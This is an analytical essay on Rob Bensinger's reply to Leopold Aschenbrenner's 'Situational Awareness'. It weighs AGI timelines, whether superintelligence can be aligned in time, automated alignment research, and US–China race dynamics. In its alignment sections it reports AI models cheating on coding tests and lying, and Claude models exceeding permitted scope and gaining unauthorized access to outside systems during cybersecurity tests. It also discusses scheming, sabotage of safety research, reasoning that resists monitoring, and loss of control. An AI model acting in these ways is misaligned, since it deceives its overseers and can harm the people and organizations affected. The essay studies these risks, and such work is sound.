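# Rob Bensinger's Reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

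## What Aschenbrenner argued and what Bensinger accepted

On June 4, 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence. He argued that AI far more capable than any human would probably exist before 2030, and that the United States had to build it before China did. Two days later Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted a short reply. Bensinger agreed that such AI might be close. But he denied that anyone would know how to control it in time, and called on governments to stop its development everywhere instead of racing to build it first.

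Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work of skilled people. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to reliably pursue what its developers intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Aschenbrenner and Bensinger disagree about whether alignment is tractable, meaning whether the time, knowledge and institutions people will actually have are enough to align a superintelligence.

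### Aschenbrenner's chain of argument

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company launched in 2023 to solve the alignment problem within four years and disbanded in 2024. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in The New Atlantis, relates his account that he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He then founded an investment fund for AGI, which gave him a financial stake in his forecasts.

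In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter, Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". His test for AGI is whether a system can do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. He bases his forecast on counting orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases, in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts as one OOM, just as using ten times the computing power would.

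Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's models gained 4.5 to 6 OOMs and rose, in his comparison, from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected two or three OOMs from bigger computers and one to three from better algorithms, for a total of three to six. His best guess was about five, or a 100,000-fold increase. He also counted "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or more time to reason. A second jump of the same size would take models from the high-school student's level to that of an expert with a doctorate, or higher. He admitted that the error bars were large, and he saw a real chance that progress would stall because developers were running out of internet text to train on.

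The next step is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research themselves and rapidly advance from AGI to superintelligence. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. Human researchers had been improving algorithms by about half an OOM a year, so a decade of their work comes to about five OOMs. If the automated researchers did that work in a year, AI would make another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from AGI.

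Aschenbrenner spends much of the chapter on reasons this might fail. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a million times as many of them would have to share the same machines. He accepts the point, and claims only that a millionfold increase in labor would speed progress tenfold. The version of the objection he found most compelling came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academic researchers add little to progress at the leading labs, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics were working on other problems, did not know the labs' unpublished methods, and could not think at ten or a hundred times human speed.

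Diminishing returns are another worry, since ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Aschenbrenner responds with what he calls napkin math. In four years, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while the research staff of a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a lab run a hundred times more automated research, and the next hundredfold gain takes only ten times more effort, then each gain provides more than enough research effort to produce the next. The calculation is rough because the staffing figure is a guess and he extends a trend from teams of hundreds to a workforce of a hundred million. In his more cautious schedule, AI engineers speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, AI researchers automate over 90 percent of the work a year later, and superintelligence arrives from 2028 or 2029 onward.

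In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner claims that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that China can still compete. He therefore expects the US government to take over. He predicts a national AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs merging into it more or less voluntarily, and calls it *The Project*, which is also the title of his chapter on it. He says this is mainly a forecast, but he does recommend an American-led victory, with enough of a lead to use some of it for safety. In *Parting Thoughts* he concludes that the United States cannot simply pause.

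### Bensinger's reply

MIRI is a nonprofit research organization that aims to address the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024). In 2024 its leaders prioritized policy, communications and governance research over technical alignment work. Its new objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier (the most advanced) AI systems worldwide (MIRI, 2024). MIRI published that strategy on May 29, eight days before Bensinger's reply.

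Bensinger joined MIRI in 2013 and had done most of its communications work since 2014, as Howe recounts in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. By June 2024 he was the veteran of a small team managed by Gretta Duleba. He wrote the reply in a personal capacity, but it is also a fair guide to MIRI's position. On his LessWrong profile, he warns that his posts give his own views and not necessarily his employer's, but adds that the two "agree about an awful lot". MIRI promoted the reply in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on June 14, and Howe later listed it among the year's highlights on X.

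Bensinger first posted the reply on X (formerly Twitter), then copied it to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites with a long history of debate about AI risk. He opened with three points he thought Aschenbrenner got right and praised him for speaking candidly about them.

Bensinger loosely agreed with Aschenbrenner about timing, but not with his reasoning. He wrote that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years away, not 50 or more. Counting from June 2024, that means roughly 2029 to 2039, though elsewhere in the post he allowed for "the next decade or two". Aschenbrenner's dates fall at the early end of this range or just before it. Bensinger thought that Aschenbrenner's arguments had "a lot of holes". He did not list them, but a comment he left under the post suggests one. He did not think anyone could reasonably predict how much more computing power than GPT-4 the first world-endangering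 system would need, and counting OOMs is a way of making that kind of prediction.

They also agreed that mistakes with this technology could kill everyone, but they emphasized different risks. Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that, on the historical view, the greatest existential risk was that people would use AI to build new means of mass destruction. He treated loss of control as a further danger. Bensinger considers loss of control the main danger and thinks it matters little who has the technology.

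The remaining point on which Bensinger and Aschenbrenner agreed was about the companies. Bensinger called current developers "fundamentally unserious" about the core risks and wanted them to protect their intellectual property and stop publishing it. Aschenbrenner had made the same complaint at length. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep American secrets from China, but for someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence, secrecy has the more basic use of limiting how many people can.

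Where Bensinger leaves the chain is the step from superintelligence to national power. A superintelligence gives its builder a military advantage only if the builder controls it. Aschenbrenner, in his outline of *Situational Awareness*, calls such control an unsolved technical problem but a solvable one, and he hoped that AI systems would do much of the solving. Bensinger thought this was the wrong answer, and most of his post follows from that. He did not number his steps, but they amount to this:

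1. Superintelligence may come soon, perhaps within 5 to 15 years.
2. People will not be able to align it in that time.
3. So whoever builds it, everyone dies.
4. Governments can stop anyone from building it.

Therefore governments should halt its development, internationally and indefinitely.

Premise 3 is less absolute in the post than in this outline. Bensinger presents universal death as the "more normal outcome" if the field continues as it has been, which leaves room for luck and for a change of course. Premise 1 matters mostly for its effect on premise 2. Bensinger allows that superintelligence might one day be more than a doomsday device, if it were 50 or 150 years away and researchers fundamentally understood what they were doing. If it arrives early, they won't have that time. His argument therefore holds even if the dates are quite wrong, as long as superintelligence arrives before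 researchers know how to align it.

In the post, Bensinger words premise 3 as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". MIRI quoted the line from his reply in its June 2024 newsletter. In September 2025, fifteen months after the post, it became the title of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which Bensinger announced as MIRI's major attempt to warn policymakers and the public. It is uncertain whether he coined the line, but the belief behind it was certainly older, as he had posted an essay titled "The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin" in April 2023.

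Aschenbrenner seems never to have answered the reply in public. One commenter on it, who had pressed him on LessWrong and by private message about international coordination, said he never responded. But he had already dismissed the general position in *Parting Thoughts*, where he credits the "doomers" with seeing AGI coming, then calls their thinking ossified and their proposals unworkable. He singles out calls for an indefinite pause and claims of a 99 percent p(doom), the probability someone assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Bensinger's argument does not require such extreme confidence, because a much lower probability would still make a race look reckless to most people.

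### The timing premise in 2026

Aschenbrenner's dates are specific enough to check. In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026), Edison graded eight of his predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two still open and two too early to judge. Effective compute had grown at about the pace he expected, models were matching graduates on tests of knowledge work, and capital spending had exceeded his forecast. He was wrong that open models, which anyone can download, would fade. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. That error affects whether a country can keep a lead, but has little bearing on how soon superintelligence might come.

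Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast looked wrong at first. Harris, in *How did Leopold do* (2026), reported in March that Aschenbrenner had predicted AI revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and that the most generous figure was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Todd's number combines two companies, so it isn't directly comparable to the forecast, but the gap had mostly closed. Harris's and Edison's scorecards are less independent than they appear, because Harris had Anthropic's model Claude do the substantive analysis and Edison also relied on Claude for research and drafting.

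Edison left open the most important prediction here, AGI by 2027, because no system had yet shown it could carry out research from start to finish on its own. In the year since, forecasters who bet on slower progress have done poorly. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence, who now works at the evaluation group METR, made predictions in mid-January about what AI would do in 2026. Within weeks, those about software already felt much too conservative (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the blogger thought the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had probably proved wrong too, though the case turned out to be more ambiguous than it first seemed.

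Results from the second half of the year point the same way. Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in "Rewriting Bun in Rust", described how Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof behind Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), "Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...", which refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain basic computing problems are. Work of this kind is a large part of what a researcher or engineer does. But both tasks had a clear endpoint, and Aschenbrenner's test covers the whole job, including deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing time.

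None of this confirms the intelligence explosion, which Edison marked as too early to grade. Kannegieter (2024) complained in Lawfare that Aschenbrenner based his case for imminent AGI on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. A good record on chips and spending does not resolve that complaint, because trends in effective compute can hold for years even if the step from AGI to superintelligence is slower than he thought.

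Bensinger's premise is much weaker than Aschenbrenner's forecast. Edison collected other forecasts of AGI, and they cluster inside or near Bensinger's window. In February 2026, the forecasting community Metaculus gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2033. The latest date came from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which put the 50 percent mark at 2040. Superintelligence would come later than AGI by some unknown interval, so a few of these forecasts would put it past 2039. They still give very little support to the view Bensinger was arguing against, that superintelligence is 50 or more years away. A reader who thinks Aschenbrenner's 2027 date is a decade too early can accept premise 1 as it stands.

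## Can superintelligence be aligned in the time available?

Aschenbrenner's chapter *Superalignment* argues that alignment is tractable and offers both a plan and warnings. The warnings already include much of Bensinger's criticism of the plan.

### Aschenbrenner's plan

In 2024 developers aligned chatbots mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces answers, people rate them, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. This works only while the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Aschenbrenner imagines a superhuman system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code hid a security backdoor, so training could not penalize the system for adding one. He saw early signs of the problem in raters' pay, which had risen from a few dollars to about $100 an hour as the work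 came to need experts.

To show what might go wrong, he describes a system that learns by trial and error to run a business and make money. Lying, fraud and hacking can all be profitable, so training may reinforce them. Its developers would want to add constraints such as "don't lie" and "don't break the law", but they can't train a system to respect rules when they can't see it breaking them.

In the first of the plan's two stages, people align "somewhat-superhuman" systems, the ones that would start the intelligence explosion. An AI that matches a human researcher at everything will be far better at some things, such as coding, so even these systems would surpass their supervisors in some areas. Aschenbrenner compares this to a smart high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising true superintelligence to a first grader doing the same.

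Aschenbrenner hopes to get through the first stage with several lines of research. One relies on the fact that judging work is usually easier than doing it. A paper, for example, takes months to write but hours to assess. That advantage eventually runs out, and he notes that GPT-3 could not reliably detect bad behavior by GPT-4. Scalable oversight extends the advantage by giving the human supervisor AI assistants. If an assistant points out that line 394,894 of a program looks suspicious, the human can check that line instead of reading the whole program. Aschenbrenner expects this to help when the output is too long for a person to check, but to help less when the ideas are too advanced for a person to understand, as quantum physics would be for someone who knew only Newtonian physics.

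Aschenbrenner hopes that a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will generalize and stay honest on questions they can't. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had studied a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, and found that generalization closed part of the gap between them. He also counts on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He considers complete reverse-engineering a moonshot and has more faith in less ambitious tools, such as a "lie detector" that identifies the internal activity associated with lying. He also thinks the first AGIs may well reason in a chain of thought, written in English, that people could read.

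The second stage begins once people trust these systems. Aschenbrenner sees no way for humans to align a true superintelligence directly, so developers would set millions of automated researchers to work on the problem. This approach, called automated alignment research, was the founding strategy of OpenAI's Superalignment team. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, discussed it in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP. The plan was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Aschenbrenner adds that labs should be willing to give this work a large share of their computing power, and should have extremely high confidence in their methods before each tenfold increase in effective compute.

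Aschenbrenner calls himself "incredibly bullish" on the technical problem of alignment. He argues that deep learning often does what its developers meant, and that easy discoveries remain because only a few dozen people are seriously looking for them. In an earlier post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, he similarly wrote that the research was not on track but the problem was solvable.

The speed of the intelligence explosion frightens Bensinger. If AI goes from human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, people will have little time to find out where their alignment methods fail, and the first serious failure they see may already be a catastrophe. He asks whether anyone could trust alignment research done by AI systems whose own alignment was in doubt. He also suspects that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, which has clearer measures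 of success.

Aschenbrenner thinks misalignment is probably not the biggest risk. He also fears new weapons, destructive wars, and dictatorships that superintelligence could keep in power for billions of years. These fears help explain why he accepts a plan of muddling through. In a footnote, he admits that this is "in some sense a terrible plan" given the stakes, but says it may be the only one available.

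### Bensinger's objections

Bensinger quoted that footnote in his reply. A terrible plan is defensible only if nothing better exists, and he thought a halt was better. In the post, he said little about why he expected alignment to fail, beyond observing that the field is young and relies on guesswork. He gave most of his reasons in the comments.

Bensinger objected that the plan needs major scientific breakthroughs very quickly, some of them on problems nobody has identified yet. To keep its lead, the government running the project would often have to decide within weeks or months whether to trust a system unlike any before it. He compared this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock.

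He also argued that alignment had never been a fast field, and that slow progress in safety and robustness had surprised forecasters. When a reader asked for the source, another commenter guessed that he meant a forecasting contest that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had organized in 2021. The contest's robustness test, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures how well a program classifies small pictures that someone has altered to fool it. After a year, the best score was 66.6 percent, below the forecast of 70.4. Models beat the forecasts on the other three tests. They scored 50.3 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems (against a forecast of 12.7), 67.5 on MMLU, a test of specialized knowledge (against 57.1), and 75.3 on a video-recognition test (against 73.0).

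This is weak evidence about alignment. It comes from one benchmark in one year, and the shortfall of 3.8 points is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which the video models beat their forecast. The shortfall also depends on what the forecasters expected, so a field could disappoint them and still be moving quickly. And misclassifying an altered image is different from having the wrong goals. A survey that another commenter mentioned is more relevant. When asked whether current work was on track to solve alignment before AGI, alignment researchers most often answered "somewhat disagree".

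One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the slow progress so far was made by human researchers, and that the plan would add many AI ones. Bensinger replied that such an AI would have to be limited enough to be safe and honest, yet capable enough to help greatly with alignment. He thought few possible systems would meet both conditions, and perhaps none that people could build with the methods they are likely to have. Even if someone built one, they would need a way either to know that it was honest or to check its solutions, and Bensinger expected them to have neither. Checking an answer is only sometimes easier than finding it, and he thought solutions to alignment would be particularly hard to check.

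None of this makes alignment impossible, and Bensinger allows that it could succeed on a much longer schedule. He and Aschenbrenner agree that the problem is unsolved but disagree about whether researchers will solve it before somebody builds a superintelligence. Bensinger's argument requires only the prediction that they won't.

He was somewhat unsure even of that prediction. He could not rule out a string of breakthroughs, and he wanted some people to keep working on alignment, but he thought success too unlikely for anyone to base their plans on it. He also complained that alignment researchers had so far mainly brought AGI closer. Aschenbrenner gives an example in another footnote, where he says that safety researchers invented RLHF, which he calls the biggest breakthrough for AI's commercial success.

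### Whether AI can do the research

Joe Carlsmith made a qualified case for automating alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks people have "a real shot" at building AI that safely does this research as well as the best human experts. He worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy at the time and moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025 (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

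Carlsmith's essay bears on Bensinger's narrow target. He expects that an AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of alignment research at that level, so somebody would probably have a capable enough system for some period before any loss of control. Getting honest work out of it would be harder. The AI might be scheming, by which Carlsmith means working against its developers in pursuit of power, and might then sabotage its research or withhold its best ideas. Or people might not give the work enough time and money. Carlsmith calls any of these failures plausible.

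He sorts research by how people check it. In capabilities research, they can often see whether a number went up. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments expose mistakes. But some of it is closer to philosophy, where people can only think hard about whether the argument is right. He would automate the experimental work first, then use that work to develop better ways of checking the rest. This answers Bensinger only if the experimental work makes enough progress before capabilities get too far ahead.

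Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt that it would. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming. The research must ultimately produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe. Nobody can measure this directly without putting the system where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how strong it is. People make systematic mistakes in such judgments, and an AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers miss.

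The evidence is also hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next system is not scheming, that all depend on the same unproven assumption. As an illustration, suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each study always comes out well if the system is safe and half the time if it is scheming. Ten good results from independent studies would cut the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, and that all ten studies would therefore come out well even if the system were scheming, the probability would be about 9 percent, even though every paper reported its results correctly.

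In most sciences later work exposes such errors, but in alignment one overconfident assessment could lead to a misaligned system being used before anyone noticed. Bowkis and colleagues find serious open problems in the two remedies they consider most promising, generalization and scalable oversight, which are also two of Aschenbrenner's bets. Existing oversight methods split a hard question into parts, but they depend on a person judging each part correctly, and they have no good way to combine correlated answers.

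Their paper is mostly argument, with a little data about current systems. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. Many such errors are still easy to catch, and the paper proposes research that might solve the problems it describes. The paper also complicates Bensinger's alternative, because human researchers make undetected errors too, and fifty more years would not let them test their methods on a superintelligence without building one. The extra time would help only if they learned enough to predict how such a system would behave.

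Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, was more hopeful at the start of the year. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he wrote that an automated alignment researcher was "in sight". Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. He expected human researchers to be able to follow the work of a human-level AI researcher, since alignment is their own field. He also reasoned that if humans can work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI of equal ability can too.

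Yet Leike also reported that his team had spent much of 2025 trying to supervise AI on hard tasks without clear right answers, had made little progress, and didn't really know why. He counts automated alignment research among those tasks. To get around the problem, he wants to make more of alignment measurable, let the models try many ideas, and have them replicate the interesting results. Bowkis and colleagues would say that someone still has to judge what the measurements prove. So one of the best-placed optimists reported little progress on the point that Bensinger had singled out as extraordinarily difficult.

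The time available may be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Automation can speed up alignment research too, but it may speed up capabilities research more. AI's great successes of 2026, such as the proofs and the translated programs, came on tasks with a clear test of success, and capabilities research has more such tasks.

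### What current models show

Leike's optimism came mostly from tests of existing models. In an automated audit, one AI puts a second in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that the second can prevent only by harming people, and a third grades the response. The results worried him early in 2025, when models trained with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied, as some theories of misalignment had predicted. But between May and November, each new Claude model he compared did better than the last. Fairly simple additions to the training data also reduced harmful actions by models working as agents to essentially zero. Models sometimes behave better because they recognize a test, but his team's best guess was that this explained little of Claude's improvement.

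His colleague Evan Hubinger thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", though he titled his post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). The models both men were assessing included their own employer's. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise found that more capable models were better aligned, but judged that the improvement was not keeping up with the stakes.

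The months that followed were less encouraging. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's earlier *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, one of them in January, the month of Leike's post. In all four, Claude had wrongly been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The incidents show that a good audit score guarantees little in a setting the audit didn't cover, though they don't reveal a hidden plan to take power.

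Ajeya Cotra, who writes Planned Obsolescence, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

Interpretability could settle such doubts, and Aschenbrenner's guesses about it have held up fairly well. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire still hopes for complete understanding.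 He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the early evidence and can now understand most neurons even in very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

The tools that take fewer resources have improved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one AI module to describe a model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Lindsey reports that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defense.

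Models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to stop thinking in English, but hoped simple measures would keep models' reasoning readable for longer.

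METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the July models was low. But they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training, and a superintelligence would not have those limits. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

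Good results on today's models are therefore stronger evidence for the first stage of Aschenbrenner's plan than for the second. They make it more likely that developers can align systems slightly more capable than current ones, and they weaken the case that every highly trained agent will turn deceptive. They are much weaker evidence about systems whose work nobody can follow. Leike calls current alignment work "easy mode" for this reason, and Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote against extrapolating from current models to vastly superhuman ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

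Premise 2, stated without qualification, says that people will not align superintelligence in time, which is more than this evidence shows. The evidence does support the version in Bensinger's comments, that nobody should make plans that depend on success. The chance of success also depends on what people do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, thinks the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7 percent with large investments in safety and the political will for international coordination. Aschenbrenner doubted that such coordination would happen and expected a lead over China to provide the time for safety work.

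## Is there a race that a country can win?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win because he thinks superintelligence would be a weapon its owner could use. If Bensinger's third premise is right and building superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, the United States would gain nothing by building it first.

### A decisive weapon or a doomsday device

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage he expects from superintelligence to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that if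 automated scientists did a century's worth of military research in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

He thinks such a lead would defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that drones so small could carry enough battery power to do much, though he thought superintelligence might undermine deterrence in other ways.

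Aschenbrenner also fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. A leader whose army and police were obedient machines would not have to fear a coup or an uprising.

All this assumes that the winner controls what it has built, as the coalition's commanders controlled their weapons. Bensinger instead compares superintelligence to a doomsday device whose builders eventually make a fatal error and kill everyone. A commenter on LessWrong objected that both superpowers built nuclear weapons even though a nuclear war would have annihilated them. Bensinger answered that guns also kill the people they hit, but that doesn't make a gun strategically similar to a smarter-than-human AI. A government can keep nuclear weapons for decades without being destroyed by them because it decides whether to fire, but it would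 have no such choice with a superintelligence it didn't control.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's own assumptions imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or interfere, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage therefore requires a very fast leap in capability, which leaves the least time to develop ways to control the AI. And a system that could overpower any army could also overpower the army of the country that built it.

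Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument does not establish premise 3. It shows that the danger grows with the prize. A reader who shares Aschenbrenner's optimism about alignment could accept that and still think the prize worth the risk. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a country would win even if it kept control. The few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over other countries, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner hopes that "the wisdom of the Framers" would restrain them.

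### What the lead is for

Bensinger paraphrases *Situational Awareness* as saying that AI is an awesome technology and America should race to build it, reap the benefits and triumph over its enemies. The paraphrase captures Aschenbrenner's ambition but leaves out most of his fear. He repeatedly warns of self-destruction, and much of his case for winning is that it would give America time to be careful.

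He wants what he calls a healthy lead of about two years, so that the United States could spend part of it on safety, for instance by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion. He expects that with a two-month lead, it would rush ahead with no margin for safety. Once an American victory was clear, he would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation.

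The value of a lead depends on how hard alignment is. Extra months matter little if it is easy, and two years will not be enough if it takes the 50 or 150 years that Bensinger mentions. The plan works best if alignment is hard enough that a rushed project would fail but easy enough that a slightly slower one would succeed. Aschenbrenner gives reasons to think the problem is solvable, but none to think its difficulty falls in this range.

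The American lead is now in doubt. According to Edison's scorecard, open Chinese models are only three to six months behind, so the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner suggests would use up the entire lead. Unreleased American models may be further ahead, but Aschenbrenner warned that China could steal them, or the methods behind them, unless the labs greatly improved their security.

A large lead would also give a rival a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, Chinese leaders might risk a limited strike on American data centers to stop it. Those leaders might hold back if they didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no reason to race. They might also hold back if the United States could hide its progress, which is unlikely for such a large project, or if they thought they could still win, which requires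 a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Aschenbrenner himself wrote that countries would have a strong incentive to disable each other's computing clusters, and he intended his deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But he would offer the deal only once the United States was clearly going to win, when China would have the most reason to strike.

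### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Several commenters on LessWrong thought that countries would race even if they accepted most of what Bensinger said. One argued that even if the chance of doom were 95 percent, the other 5 percent would matter, because whoever builds superintelligence first would probably dominate the world. He called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

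A simple example with illustrative values, not estimates, shows when he is right. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, life under a rival's safely controlled superintelligence at 0.3, a world in which both sides halt at 0.8, and a safe victory at 1. If both sides build superintelligence, each has an even chance of finishing first, so survival is worth 0.65 on average. Let p be p(doom), so the chance of surviving once anyone builds is 1 − p.

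| What the countries do | Value to this country | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It builds and the rival halts | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Both build | 0.65(1 − p) | 0.62 | 0.065 |
| It halts and the rival builds | 0.3(1 − p) | 0.285 | 0.03 |

The columns use the figures that a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave for Aschenbrenner's camp (5 percent) and MIRI's (90 percent). At 5 percent, the commenter on LessWrong is right, because building beats halting whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore build and get 0.62, although both would have preferred the 0.8 they would get if both halted.

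At 90 percent, he is right only if the rival builds. In that case this country does better by building too, because 0.065 is more than 0.03. If the rival halts, building cuts the country's payoff from 0.8 to 0.1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if he trusts the others to do the same. In this example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once p passes 0.2.

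*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post responding to Aschenbrenner, gives a general rule for finding that point. If doom is r times as bad as winning is good, both measured from a world in which nobody builds, the threshold is p = 1/(1 + r). In the table, doom costs 0.8 and winning gains 0.2, so r is 4 and the threshold is 20 percent. If r is 9, the threshold falls to 10 percent. For someone who thinks winning would be as good as doom would be bad, perhaps because superintelligence might end aging, the threshold is 50 percent.

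The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make cooperation riskier. At p = 0.5, the country in the table should halt if it thinks its rival is at least 37 percent likely to halt too. If it considered defeat as bad as extinction, that figure would rise to 45 percent. Greater danger lowers the figure, to about 5 percent at p = 0.9.

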